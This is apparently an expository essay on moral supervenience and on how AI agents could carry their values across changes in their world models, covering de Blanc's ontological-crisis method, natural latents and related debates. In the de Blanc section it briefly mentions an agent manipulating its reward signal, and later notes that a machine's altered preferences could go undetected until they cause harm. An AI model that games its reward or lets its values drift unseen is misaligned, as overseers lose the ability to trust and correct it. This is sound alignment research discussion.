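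If the base contains every property, the supervenience thesis is trivial. Wrongness is a property, so if one act is wrong and another isn't, they automatically differ in some property. Even someone who thought that one of two otherwise identical thefts was wrong and the other was fine could accept this. A base is also less useful if it includes properties that only one individual can have. If being Ann is a base property, nobody else can share all of Ann's base properties, so supervenience never requires us to judge another person as we judge her. The encyclopedia credits Emad Atiq with suggesting that the base should contain only *repeatable* properties, which different individuals could share.

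### McPherson's definition

Seeking a thesis that everyone could accept, Ridge proposed that two possible worlds can't differ normatively unless they also differ in their non-normative or descriptive properties. Someone who identifies goodness with pleasantness can accept this because pleasantness is descriptive, and someone who thinks no words are purely descriptive can still accept a non-normative base. But a naturalist might hold that goodness is a basic property that only moral words can express. If goodness could also vary on its own, two worlds might differ in goodness without differing in anything Ridge's base includes.

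McPherson defined the base differently, and Roberts (2018), in *Why believe in normative supervenience?*, adapts his definition. A property is *normativity-involving* if it is one of the irreducible normative properties that non-naturalists believe in, or if we can't explain what it is to have the property without mentioning one of those. All other properties are base properties, even if our language can't describe them, because the definition doesn't depend on language. The base therefore includes God's wishes, and also pleasantness, whether or not it is identical to goodness.

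For a non-naturalist, supervenience on this base is a substantial claim, because wrongness lies outside the base yet can't vary unless something inside it does. Roberts notes that the claim is trivially true for a naturalist. If naturalism is correct, no property is normativity-involving, so wrongness is a base property and supervenes on itself. This triviality was no problem for McPherson, who wanted a premise to use against non-naturalists. But an agent that doesn't know whether naturalism is true can't tell whether it has learned anything from the thesis.

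Roberts also doubts that the meanings of moral words guarantee even this version. An act might be kind because it was considerate, and considerate because it was thoughtful, and perhaps we can never finish explaining its kindness by base properties alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that it is very hard to believe that Doris's act could be brave in one world and not in another that shared every base property. Roberts could agree and still hold that someone who believed this could happen would not be misusing the word "brave".

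### Choosing a base before the physics is known

An agent that expects to replace its physics wants a supervenience base that the new physics won't overturn. It can make the base safer by including more properties, but it can then draw fewer conclusions. Suppose its model records whether each act harms someone, whether that person consented, and whether anyone was deceived. These three properties give 2³ = 8 complete descriptions, and 2⁸ = 256 ways to label them right or wrong. If the model also records whether the act breaks a god's command, there are 16 descriptions and 65,536 labellings. Supervenience on all four properties is safer, because it holds whenever supervenience on the first three does, and also if divine commands are the only other thing that matters. But it leaves 256 times as many labellings open.

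| Base | Who could reject the thesis | What an agent could conclude from it |
|---|---|---|
| Properties in current physics | Anyone who thinks that physicists have missed something that matters | Its current physics already includes everything that matters |
| Natural properties | Someone who thinks that a god's wishes could matter | It can ignore the supernatural |
| Properties that are not normativity-involving | Some non-naturalists | Some complete description fixes moral value, but its own model may omit part of it |
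| All properties | Nobody | Nothing |

Physicalists, who think that everything is physical or depends on the physical, have a similar problem. As *Physicalism and Moorean Supervenience* observes, if "future physics" just means the theory that accounts for everything, then it is trivial that everything depends on physics. An agent would gain as little by defining its final world model as one that contains whatever morality supervenes on. To find out whether a particular model was final, the agent would have to check that the model left out nothing that mattered, which requires already knowing something about what matters.

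McPherson's account of the base properties would still apply under almost any new physics, since physicists are unlikely to propose properties that can't be defined without mentioning moral ones. The properties in the new model would therefore all be base properties, but there might be others if experience is something over and above the physical. Roberts points out that supervenience on the physical is a conceptual truth only if we can establish physicalism by reasoning alone.

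### Whether machines have a different base

In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) considers what would follow if future AI systems had ethical views of their own, and argues that "the class of natural properties is 'species'-relative". For humans, natural facts include facts about neurons, hormones, beliefs and institutions. For an AI system, the basic entities are things like weight matrices (the tables of numbers that determine how a neural network behaves), and a property is natural only if one can specify it in computational terms. Lu concludes that empathy is natural for humans but has no direct counterpart in AI, and that properties that require conscious experience can't be natural for an AI system without some artificial form of consciousness.

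If this were right, "morality supervenes on the natural" would express one thesis for us and another for a machine. The machine's version could easily be false, because two patients might share every property the machine classified as natural while only one of them was in pain.

But Lu's examples mostly concern what humans and AI systems consist of and which states they can be in. That doesn't determine which properties are natural. Botanists can't photosynthesise, but photosynthesis is still a natural process to them. Similarly, engineers can study weight matrices, and a forecasting system can represent wind and air pressure even though it consists of numbers in a computer. If natural properties are those that scientific methods can investigate, then hormones and weight matrices are natural for everyone.

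Lu's claim is more plausible for a base defined by language. An AI system might develop descriptive terms that have no human translation, and it might lack terms for some human experiences. Defining the base as "whatever our descriptive words pick out" would then give people and the system different bases. Lu allows that a more abstract notion of the natural might cover both. McPherson's definition already provides a base that both could use, because it doesn't depend on who is doing the describing.

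### Moral principles as laws

Whichever base we choose, we can ask whether two situations that share all their base properties must be morally alike in *every* possible world. Kit Fine in 2002 and Gideon Rosen in 2020 suggested a weaker kind of necessity, *normative necessity*, which is like the necessity of natural laws. On their view, whatever follows from the fundamental moral principles is normatively necessary, but those principles could have been different, as perhaps the laws of nature could.

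Anandi Hattiangadi sets out Rosen's definition in *Moral Supervenience*. A true proposition $p$ is *fact-independent* if it would still have been true whatever the non-normative facts had been. In symbols, for every purely non-normative proposition $q$,

$$q \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} p,$$

where the boxed arrow means "if $q$ had been the case, $p$ would have been the case". If utilitarianism is the true moral principle, for example, it would still have been true if gravity had been twice as strong. A proposition is normatively necessary if it is itself fact-independent, or if it is true in every possible world where all our fact-independent moral principles are true.

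Suppose a runaway tram will kill five people unless its driver steers it onto a track where it will kill one. If utilitarianism is true in our world, the driver may steer. On Rosen's view, there could also be a world with exactly the same natural history but Kantian principles, where the driver acts wrongly by steering. Two drivers in a single world could not differ in this way, because the same principles would apply to both.

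Rosen has to explain why most philosophers have thought it impossible for two worlds to differ only morally. We are confident, for instance, that anyone exactly like Martin Luther King would have been a good person. Hattiangadi points out that we judge such claims by considering the worlds most similar to ours, which have our moral principles, so Rosen can accept them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rosen adds that our judgements about very remote worlds may be unreliable, and that we may confuse normative impossibility with metaphysical impossibility.

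James Dreier objects that Rosen's view makes goodness depend too much on luck. If Rosen is right, a parent in a natural duplicate of our world could love a child exactly as parents do here, and the love could be evil. It is hard to believe that we are merely lucky that ours isn't. Rosen can answer that no change in the non-moral facts would have made our love evil. But it would still be a brute accident that our world has the moral principles it does, and Sidgwick thought that we could not accept such accidents in ethics.

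### Conceiving of a different morality

Hattiangadi argues that non-naturalists in particular should accept that these worlds are possible:

1. Let *N* be a complete non-moral description of our world, including everyone's psychology, together with the statement that nothing more exists. Suppose that utilitarianism is true, so the driver may steer.
2. It is conceivable that *N* is true and the driver may not steer.
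3. If this is conceivable, it is possible.
4. So there is a possible world that shares all our natural facts but not all our moral ones.

A description is conceivable in this sense only if a perfect reasoner, who could fill in every detail, would find no contradiction in it. Step 2 would fail if the meanings of moral words settled what the driver may do. Like Blackburn, Hattiangadi thinks they don't, since a Kantian need not misunderstand them. Hattiangadi argues against Cuneo and Shafer-Landau's moral fixed points by imagining a community called the Evils, who talk much as we do but think it permissible to torture people just for being an inconvenience. As with Moral Twin Earth, we plainly disagree with them, but if having moral concepts required condemning such torture, we would merely be talking past each other.

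A perfect reasoner might also be able to work out the moral truths from *N* if natural facts completely explained them. Hattiangadi denies that they do, using an argument from Mark Schroeder and Pekka Väyrynen. Suppose the driver is permitted to steer because fewer people will die. *N* also includes the exact pattern of activity in the driver's brain, which is morally irrelevant. A complete explanation has to include the fact that the number of deaths is morally relevant, and this is itself a moral fact.

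Some violations of supervenience are much harder to imagine than others. Few people can picture a world exactly like ours in which Hitler did nothing wrong. Alison Hills attributes this to our unwillingness to imagine something so repugnant, and notes that we can easily imagine a well-meant lie as either permissible or impermissible. Hattiangadi needs only mild cases like the lie for her argument, and allows that something might rule out the Hitler case.

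Step 3 is harder to defend. We can conceive of water not being H₂O, but this is impossible, because what "water" refers to depends on what the stuff in our rivers turns out to be. Hattiangadi argues that on a non-naturalist view, "good" refers to the same irreducible property however the natural world turns out, so no such discovery could show that a coherent moral description is impossible.

Because of the non-moral words in *N*, the world we conceive of might still not be a natural duplicate of ours. If "mass" names whatever property plays a certain role in physics, some other property, mass\*, might play that role there. Hattiangadi replies that it would be very odd if the driver's permission to steer depended on whether the tram had mass or mass\*.

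The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to the argument with a different comparison. Someone who has forgotten the atomic number of plutonium can conceive of its being 100 and of its being 110. They should not conclude that one plutonium atom could have 100 protons and another 110, because whatever the number is, all plutonium has it. We can likewise be unsure whether utilitarianism is true and still deny that it is true in only some of the worlds naturally identical to ours. But we know why the number of protons can't vary, since it is part of what plutonium is. A non-naturalist, who denies that goodness has a natural definition, needs some other explanation.

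Mathematics may be a better model. Nobody can prove or disprove certain mathematical statements from the usual axioms, so perhaps even a perfect reasoner would find no contradiction in such a statement or its denial. Yet only one of the two can be true, and it is true in every possible world. Hattiangadi sets these cases aside because moral truths do not seem relevantly similar to them. Parfit thought that truths about reasons, like mathematical truths, were both necessary and irreducible, so he would have had grounds to reject step 3. The argument works best against non-naturalists who don't rely on the comparison with mathematics.

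### Deriving supervenience from essences

Rosen reached the same conclusion by a different argument. On one influential theory, every metaphysical necessity comes from an *essence*, or what it is to be a certain thing. Gold must have 79 protons because that is what it is to be gold. So if moral supervenience is metaphysically necessary, some essence should explain it. The essence of goodness could explain it by specifying every natural condition under which things are good, but goodness would then have a natural definition, which non-naturalists deny. The essences of natural properties can't explain it either, since what it is to be a proton has nothing to do with goodness. Rosen concluded that a non-naturalist who accepts this theory of necessity should give up metaphysical supervenience.

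Stephanie Leary replied in 2017 that *hybrid* properties could provide the missing explanation, because their essences connect them with both natural and normative properties. Toppinen (2017), in *Essentially grounded non-naturalism and normative supervenience*, sets out Leary's example of pain. Perhaps part of the essence of pain is that anyone whose C-fibres (a type of nerve fibre) are firing is in pain, and that any painful experience is bad. The firing would then guarantee pain, and pain would guarantee badness, although the essence of badness included nothing natural. Leary suggests that promises might work the same way, with certain natural conditions guaranteeing that someone has promised and the promise guaranteeing a reason to keep it.

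This would greatly help an agent with a new world model. By investigating what pain is, the agent could learn which physical states produce it and that those states are bad. But Toppinen points out that the essence of pain would have to include *all* the natural conditions sufficient for pain. If a second physical state produced pain and the essence didn't include it, supervenience would remain unexplained for creatures in that state. Given multiple realizability, the essence might have to cover octopuses, machines and arrangements that nobody has thought of. The hybrid properties together would also have to account for every case of every irreducible normative property.

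Toppinen doubts that there are any hybrid properties. Retributivists think that it is good when someone who has done something terrible suffers. Even if they are wrong, they can know exactly what pain feels like and which nerve fibres it involves, so their mistake does not seem to be about what pain is. Similarly, a utilitarian may understand promises perfectly well and still deny that a promise in itself gives anyone a reason to act. Undeserved punishment is a different kind of example. Wrongness may be part of the essence of this injustice, but its essence doesn't seem to include a sufficient natural condition, such as the victim's having committed no crime. Someone who thinks that nobody has free will might deny that anyone could deserve or fail to deserve punishment, without misunderstanding what injustice is.

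Leary could answer that people are often ignorant of essences, as everyone was of water's before chemists identified it as H₂O. Toppinen replies that the concept of water points to a hidden nature, and he finds nothing similar in the concept of unjust punishment. Pain is a better candidate for a hidden nature, since many people expect neuroscientists to learn more about what it is. But neuroscientists could at most establish (a), and only (b) connects pain with value.

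Toppinen also has a general explanation of why these proposals fail. An essence can explain why two properties go together when having one is nothing over and above having the other. Anyone who has a daughter is a parent, for example, because having a daughter is one way of having a child. A non-naturalist can't say that being in pain is just one way of being bad, because they think badness is something further. Philosophers continue to work on both proposals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists two papers from 2025, one by Matt Bedke on Rosen's view and one by McPherson and David Plunkett on Leary's.

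### If our moral principles could have been different

Suppose that Rosen is right. On Scanlon's account, the pure truths $P$ were the same in every possible world, so the natural facts $n(w)$ were enough to distinguish one world morally from another. If moral principles can vary, we have to write

$$X(w) = f(P(w), n(w)),$$

where $X(w)$ stands for the particular moral truths in a world $w$. Two worlds with the same natural facts can then differ morally, but only if their principles differ.

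Most practical uses of the mapping still work after this change. The hospital's old and new records both describe the actual world, so translating between them requires only that world's principles. Surgeons can also plan as before, because the principles would be the same whichever operation they chose. Kim's derivation still yields a complete list of the descriptions that wrong acts could fit, if we consider only worlds with our principles. Normative necessity is also more secure than a link that depends on natural law, because fact-independent principles would still be true if the laws of nature were different.

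This security does not quite extend to an agent that changes its world model. Fact-independence concerns what would have been true if physics had been different, but the agent discovers what physics has been like all along. Rosen's definition allows most worlds with quantum physics to have Kantian principles and most worlds with classical physics to have utilitarian ones. Evidence for quantum physics might then be evidence for Kantian principles. There is no obvious reason to expect such a correlation, and an agent with no reason to expect it can keep its moral principles when it revises its physics.

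Arguments that compare all possible worlds fail if moral principles differ between those worlds. Jackson could no longer infer that rightness is identical to a natural property, because his long disjunction of natural properties would match the right acts only in worlds with our principles. McPherson's challenge would also no longer apply, since non-naturalists would have no metaphysically necessary connection to explain.

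Rosen's view also makes it harder to see how anyone could know the correct moral principles. A natural duplicate of our world contains duplicates of us, and their psychology is part of the natural facts, so they presumably hold the same moral beliefs for the same reasons. Hattiangadi thinks we know moral principles much as we know what would have happened in other circumstances, by using our imagination and background beliefs, which our duplicates share. If we correctly conclude that the tram driver may steer, our duplicates in the Kantian world reach the same conclusion and are mistaken. An agent could not use a complete natural description to find out which of these worlds it was in, because the description fits both. If the principles are metaphysically necessary, there are no such duplicates, but an agent could still be wrong about which principles are necessary.

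## Agents that change their world models, 2011–2026

An agent that replaces its world model needs values for the states of the new model before it can plan, even if it knows the correct moral principles. In 2011 de Blanc tried to compute such values for artificial agents. He imagined a programmer who designs a world model, gives each of its states a value, and then lets the agent replace the model with one it has learned. The programmer may not understand the new model well enough to assign values to its states by hand.

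An agent can avoid this problem by valuing only its own inputs, which stay the same whatever the model. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI does this by always trying to maximise a reward signal. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because the signal is only a proxy for the changes in the world that the builder wants, and the agent might learn to manipulate it.

### Matching two models by their structure

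De Blanc's method applies to *finite state models*, which have a fixed list of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model enters a new state, and the agent observes something. For each action $x$, a matrix $T^x$ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. Another matrix, $A$, gives the probability of each observation in each state. The agent's possible actions and observations are the same in both models.

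The translation map $\phi$ is *stochastic*, which means that it gives each new state a probability distribution over the old states instead of a single match. If $\phi_{ij}$ is the probability that it assigns to old state $i$ for new state $j$, the value of $j$ is

$$\sum_i \phi_{ij}\,U(i).$$

De Blanc set three requirements for $\phi$:

1. It should depend only on the structure of the two models and not on how anyone has labelled their states.
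2. If the models have exactly the same structure, it should be an isomorphism, that is, a one-to-one matching that preserves the structure.
3. If they have nearly the same structure, it should nearly be an isomorphism.

He justified the third by pointing out that both models describe the same reality, so they should resemble each other.

An isomorphism can be reversed, so de Blanc also looked for a map from old states to new ones. He called it $\phi^{-1}$, though it need not be a true inverse. With both maps, an agent can use either model to simulate the other, which computer scientists call *bisimulation*. To predict the effect of an action $x$ in the new model, the agent translates the new model's state into the old model, applies the old model's prediction $T_0^x$, and translates the result back. If the maps are good, $\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi$ will be close to the new model's own prediction,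 $T_1^x$. The two models should also predict similar observations.

De Blanc measured closeness by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P(i)\log_2\frac{P(i)}{Q(i)},$$

which measures how badly $Q$ does as an approximation when $P$ is the truth. It is zero if the two distributions are the same. If a coin is fair but the approximation gives heads a 90% chance, it is 0.74 bits. For matrices, de Blanc added up the divergences of the columns. He treated each model's own probabilities as the truth and the translated ones as the approximation, and chose the pair of maps that made the total smallest:

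$$\sum_x \Big[D(T_1^x\|\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi) + D(T_0^x\|\phi T_1^x\phi^{-1})\Big] + D(A_1\|A_0\phi) + D(A_0\|A_1\phi^{-1}).$$

jimrandomh (2011) started an online discussion of the paper, in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, which drew two sceptical replies. One reader thought the problem involved so many hard philosophical questions that looking for specific algorithms was "doomed or at least highly premature". The other asked why de Blanc had chosen this divergence, which isn't symmetrical. (If the coin has a 90% chance of heads and the approximation treats it as fair, the divergence is 0.53 bits. With the two reversed, it is 0.74 bits.) The paper doesn't explain the choice, and de Blanc called the method ad hoc.

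### A corridor with an extra place

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. The agent can move left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. De Blanc thought the agent should obviously still go to the right end, though one might make a strained argument for the place just before it, because the corridor is longer than the agent expected.

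A simple search program started from random maps and improved them by small changes. It got stuck at several different solutions, and the best of ten runs produced this $\phi$:

| Old place | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old value function assigned 1 to the right end of the old corridor and 0 to everywhere else. The composite function does the same in the new corridor, as de Blanc wanted.

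He also observed that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the ends but not of the new middle place, which comes back as itself with a probability of only 0.276 and as one of its two neighbours with a probability of 0.715. This poor match would matter if the agent had wanted to stand in old place 3. The new values would then be 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0, making the middle place worth about half as much as its neighbour on the right. It would get this value because no old place corresponds to it, not because the agent is uncertain about where it is standing.

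De Blanc acknowledged that the method covers only one class of models and that the computation becomes impractical for large ones. A model with 20 yes-or-no features has 1,048,576 states, and a map between two such models has about 1.1 trillion entries. De Blanc left open how to handle continuous models, time steps of different lengths, and agents that acquire new sensors or limbs.

### What a good match can miss

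The quantity that de Blanc minimised does not include the value function $U$, so two agents with the same pair of models and opposite goals would use the same $\phi$. This makes the method general, but it also means that $\phi$ can lose a difference that matters, or that the method can fail to choose between maps with very different consequences.

For example, an agent might model a sealed room with a person inside. Its old model has two states, *in pain* and *not in pain*. Pressing a button switches between them, waiting changes nothing, and the agent can't observe anything inside the room. Its new model also has two states, $s$ and $t$, which behave in the same way. The agent can match $s$ with *in pain* and $t$ with *not in pain*, or the reverse. Both matchings are isomorphisms with a total divergence of zero, so the criterion ranks them equally, even though one would lead the agent to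 relieve the pain and the other to prolong it.

A richer model would usually break the tie, because pain has effects that an agent could observe. But observations can also lead to the wrong match. During surgery, the patient who is paralysed but aware looks and sounds just like an unconscious one. De Blanc's criterion favours maps that preserve observations, so it would tend to match both patients with the old state *unresponsive under anaesthetic* and give them the same value.

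### Human values without a physics to attach to

Wei Dai argued in 2012 that people may have the same problem as the robot that crashed when particles replaced the household objects in its model. In everyday life we treat the self, other people and inert matter as basic kinds of thing, and our values seem to apply to those. An agent can easily be selfish in such a model because one object is already labelled "self". A machine that modelled the world as particles would first need a detailed description of which particles made up itself.

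Dai thought people mostly avoid translating their values. They keep their everyday model and consult physics when they need a better prediction, so nobody has to decide which patterns of particles are pain. He called this clever but doubted it would work in a future where people could have a huge number of copies of themselves or merge into group minds. A machine that always kept its original model would face a similar risk. Its value function would always apply, but the states it applied to might come to represent something its designers never intended.

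Dai hoped that a general procedure for moving between world models might solve many ethical problems at once, but he also suggested that there might be no such procedure. Many people dislike moral arbitrariness and would accept only a principled translation. But evolution assembled our everyday models piecemeal, so there may be no principled way to translate values that depend on them. In that case, some feelings of nihilism would be justified.

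One reader replied that the problem looked *under*determined. If the only requirement is that the robot still collects change around the house, many translations satisfy it. Dai's worry still applies, because there may be no good reason to prefer one of them. The villagers who worship the grove face a similar problem. They could abandon the grove, protect it for the sake of its birds, or protect it out of respect for their ancestors, and their old values don't determine which they should do.

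### Composing values with perception

Another reader argued that our values don't become undefined when our theory of physics changes, because the world acts on our brains to produce our concepts, and we judge situations by those concepts. If $c$ is the process that maps a state of the world to a state of someone's everyday model, and $v$ is their valuation of that model, then $v \circ c$ already maps the state of the world to a value. We can therefore learn more physics, and so learn how $c$ works, without losing that valuation.

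Dai objected that $c$ would have to accept any possible state of the world as input. He could not see what process did that, since our brains have only ever operated in a small range of environments. The reader answered that describing $c$ was a separate problem from deciding what to value, and that the real difficulty comes later, when we see in detail how we reach our judgements and want to change some of them.

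That second point seems right, and it shows the problem with using $v \circ c$ unrevised, which is that the process $c$ includes our mistakes. Suppose a patient is paralysed but conscious. A surgeon who sees the patient still and silent forms the concept of an unconscious patient, so the composite assigns the patient the value of an unconscious one. The surgeon would want to correct this after learning about the paralysis. That requires knowing which parts of $c$ are errors and which are part of what the concept means, and a description of the brain doesn't include that information.

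### Unreal things and things that aren't fundamental

Commenters also distinguished between discovering that something isn't fundamental and discovering that it isn't real. Apples aren't fundamental, but they exist, so someone who values them can hope to describe them in terms of particles and keep valuing them. If there are no gods, no arrangement of particles is a god, so someone who values gods has nothing to describe. On this view, discovering that something isn't real is much more serious, and since people can lose their faith and carry on, they should also be able to carry on after learning that what they value is made of particles.

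Dai thought that loss of faith was the milder case. Removing the gods from a model that contains gods, people and matter leaves the people and matter, so all the other values still have something to apply to. The reply was that this depends on how someone's values fit together. If all their duties come from the single rule that we ought to do what God wants, they have no duties left once they stop believing in God. They could decide to do what God *would* have wanted, but this treats God like an admired fictional character. Dai doubted that anyone's values have this form. More likely, God's approval is one consideration among many, and the others remain.

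He was also less confident than his critics about the things that are real. Nobody has stated exactly which arrangements of particles count as an apple on a table, and it's unclear whether a marble apple or an apple in virtual reality would count. Usually this doesn't matter, but it does for a borderline case of pain if our values depend on it. The two kinds of discovery therefore cause different problems. The believer knows that the old value applies to nothing, whereas someone who cares about pain knows that it applies to something but can't say exactly what.

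A bad translation can be harder to notice than a crash. The reference page *Ontological Crisis* notes that a machine that no longer understood the world at all would pose no threat, but changes to a machine's preferences might go undetected until they caused harm.

### Whether better models bring values together

In *Science-informed normativity*, Richard Ngo (2022) proposed thinking about moral realism in terms of whether different ways of translating values between world models would lead to similar values. Suppose our world models keep improving and we restate our values in each new one in some reasonable way. On Ngo's account, an anti-realist expects many possible outcomes, while a realist expects only a few, or perhaps just one.

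Ngo gave an example of each tendency. An egoist cares only about their own pleasure, and a utilitarian cares about everyone's. Both then accept Parfit's view that the connections between a person now and later hold to a degree. This changes little for the utilitarian, but a reasonable egoist will start to care somewhat about people who are partly them. If the egoist used to give a certain future person a weight of 0 and now gives them 0.3, and the utilitarian gives everyone 1, the gap between them has shrunk from 1 to 0.7. (The numbers are only for illustration.)

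In the other example, two people who refuse to coerce anyone come to think of the mind as a group of subagents with different concerns. One decides that only coercion of other people matters, while the other decides that bullying oneself with guilt is also wrong and stops letting the moral subagent dominate the rest. They began with nearly the same values and ended further apart, though neither seems to have made a mistake.

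Ngo needed the word "reasonable" because some ways of restating values would never agree with the others. For example, an agent could always pretend that its old model was true and act on it. But the standards of reasonableness may change with the models too. Psychologists have found, for example, that conscious and unconscious processes give us different kinds of belief, so an old rule about "beliefs" may need restating. Ngo's answer was to ask whether ideas of rationality also converge as models improve. If they do, we can define a reasonable translation by the idea they converge on, but if they don't, any translation is allowed.

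Ngo was more optimistic about convergence in rationality than in morality, partly because of *functional decision theory*, which tells an agent to choose as if it were setting the output of every copy of its own decision procedure. Suppose two selfish copies can each pay 1 to give the other 3. If they consider only the effects of their own payments, both keep their money and neither gains anything. If they follow functional decision theory, each pays because its copy will do the same, and each gains 2. Changing how these selfish agents model their own choices makes them act a little more like altruists. Ngo admitted that the theory was incomplete and not widely accepted.

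Convergence is different from realism as most philosophers understand it. A realist can believe that one set of moral claims is true and still expect people to disagree forever. People might also converge on a false view because they share a bias or because the dissenters died out. Supervenience implies neither convergence nor lasting disagreement, since the two people who disagree about guilt can both satisfy it.

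### A standard for the map

For a moral realist, though, supervenience does supply something that de Blanc's criterion lacks. Let $M_0$ and $M_1$ give the correct moral values of the old and new states. If no state in either model lumps together situations with different moral values, both functions exist, and we can say what it would take for $\phi$ to translate moral values correctly:

$$M_1(j) = \sum_i \phi_{ij}\,M_0(i)\quad\text{for every new state } j.$$

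Suppose pain in the sealed room is worth −10 and its absence is worth 0. The map that matches pain with pain passes the test, and the reversed map fails. So there is a fact about which map is right, even though both have a divergence of zero.

But an agent would need $M_1$ to apply the test, and if it had $M_1$ it wouldn't need $\phi$. Requiring $U\circ\phi$ to satisfy supervenience on the new states wouldn't help, because the composite gives each new state exactly one value, and so meets the requirement, whatever $\phi$ is.

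A correct map preserves any mistakes in the old values, so it can produce worse values than an incorrect map. If the agent had valued pain at 0 and its absence at −10, matching pain with pain would give the wrong values, and the reversed map would give the right ones because its error would cancel the agent's. To end up with correct values, an agent needs both a correct map and correct old values, unless the errors happen to cancel.

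### Concepts that any good model must contain

Researchers have had more success with the first of these. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, asked when an agent can be sure that another agent's model contains enough information to reconstruct one of the first agent's concepts. They wanted to cover translation between people and AI systems and between old and new scientific theories.

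Suppose that Alice and Bob each have a model of two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each model explains the observations by a *latent*, a variable that the agent doesn't observe directly, such as the bias of a die. Alice's is $\Lambda^A$ and Bob's is $\Lambda^B$. Wentworth and Lorell made two assumptions:

- *Agreement on observables*: Alice and Bob give every combination of $X_1$ and $X_2$ the same probability.
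- *Mediation*: in each model, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given the latent. Once you know a die's bias, for example, the first 500 rolls tell you nothing more about the next 500.

Alice's latent is *natural* if it also satisfies *redundancy*, which means that either observation alone is enough to work it out. Wentworth and Lorell proved that $\Lambda^A$ is then a function of $\Lambda^B$, whatever latent Bob uses. A simple version of the argument goes like this:

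1. By redundancy, $\Lambda^A = f_1(X_1)$ and also $\Lambda^A = f_2(X_2)$, so these two functions always agree.
2. Fix the value of Bob's latent. By mediation, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are now independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too.
3. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither of them varies.
4. So for each value of $\Lambda^B$ there is just one value of $\Lambda^A$.

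They also proved the converse. Bob could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. Alice can therefore be certain of a translation, whichever latent Bob chooses, only if each observation alone determines hers, which is the redundancy condition.

The result still holds approximately when its conditions hold only approximately. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always shows which side was more common in the first, with an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. By the theorem, the coin's bias determines the more common side in the first batch to within about 0.12 bits.

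Temperature is their standard example of a natural latent. Any moderately large portion of a gas in equilibrium gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and once you know the temperature, observing the molecules in one portion gives you almost no information about those in a distant one. If Alice's model is the caretaker's old physics and Bob's is the new quantum one, the function from $\Lambda^B$ to $\Lambda^A$ runs from the new model to the old, just as $\phi$ does. This is progress on de Blanc's original problem, because if the quantum model explains how the two portions of gas are related and makes the same predictions about them as the old model, it must contain enough information to fix the temperature, even if it doesn't mention atoms.

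### Limits of the guarantee

The theorem requires the agents to agree about the observations, but people usually adopt a new model because it predicts something differently. In the corridor example, three steps right from the left end lead to the right end in the old model, but to the fourth of five places in the new one. The agents need to agree about only one pair of observations, so an agent can look for a pair that both models predict equally well, as classical and quantum physics do for much of everyday life. A reader of *Natural Latents* pointed out that a version for approximate agreement would be very powerful, since it would cover a case where one agent can predict the data better than the other.

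Natural latents also don't always exist. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be computed from each observation alone and the observations are independent given that quantity. The theorem proves that a function exists but doesn't construct it. As Wentworth and Lorell say, agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

*The Plan* (Wentworth, 2025) presents the work on natural latents as part of a strategy for aligning AI. The strategy is to understand abstraction well enough to read a system's internal concepts, find a good target among them, and direct the system towards it. Wentworth uses the example of a gas, where molecular collisions amplify any uncertainty about the molecules' motion until only a few quantities, such as the total energy, are useful for prediction, however intelligent the observer. He also lists what remains unknown, including how minds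 represent such quantities and what form the laws connecting them take.

Some evidence suggests that different minds share many concepts. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, and that researchers find recognisable human concepts inside neural networks. This is encouraging for ordinary concepts, but those networks learned mostly from human-made text and pictures, so the neural network finding is weaker evidence about a system that learned from something else.

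### Whether pain is a natural latent

Moral concepts fit the conditions less well than temperature does. If the two observations are a person's face and words, both indicate pain when the person burns a hand. But an actor can produce the same face and words without being in pain, and a paralysed patient can be in pain and produce neither. The two observations reliably share only visible distress. A new model that explained them would have to contain enough information to reconstruct visible distress, which is not what matters morally.

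Other observations might do better, such as recordings from two parts of the brain that might each reveal whether someone is in pain, even under anaesthetic. But to choose those recordings, and to know that the latent behind them was pain and not just wakefulness, researchers would first need an independent way to tell who was in pain. The theorem can't provide one, because it applies equally to any latent that meets its conditions.

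A commenter on Wentworth's plan objected more broadly that concepts such as love, humour and probably consciousness may be natural for humans because of how our minds work, and much less natural for an AI. The commenter also said that even if an AI had these concepts, its values might not develop as ours would when we learned more and reflected. Translation could still be possible when a concept isn't natural. Alice would have no guarantee that every good model contains the concept, but a particular Bob may still have it, especially if his mind is like hers. Researchers would have to investigate whether a given AI has a usable concept of love.

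Even a perfect translation of a moral concept might also fail to settle the moral question. Suppose the two properties called "good" in the Moral Twin Earth story were natural latents over observations that both communities agreed about. Each community could then reconstruct the other's concept exactly, but they would still disagree about whether to push the man off the bridge.

### Sharing questions as well as data

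Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* extends this approach to models with many latents. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the theory using the analogy of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of those questions. The aim is to organise the notebooks so that the clerk carries as little text as possible.

Suppose a question about fluids and a question about animal populations each need 10 pages of their own and the same 5 pages on differential equations. With two separate notebooks of 15 pages, the clerk needs 30 pages for a visitor who asks both questions. If the 5 shared pages have their own notebook with both tags, the clerk needs only 25, and still needs 15 for a visitor with one question. Good organisation therefore stores separately whatever different answers share. In the mathematical version, the notebooks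 are latents, and Eisenstat proved that two people who organise the same data nearly as well as possible will have approximately matching latents. They can then translate between their concepts.

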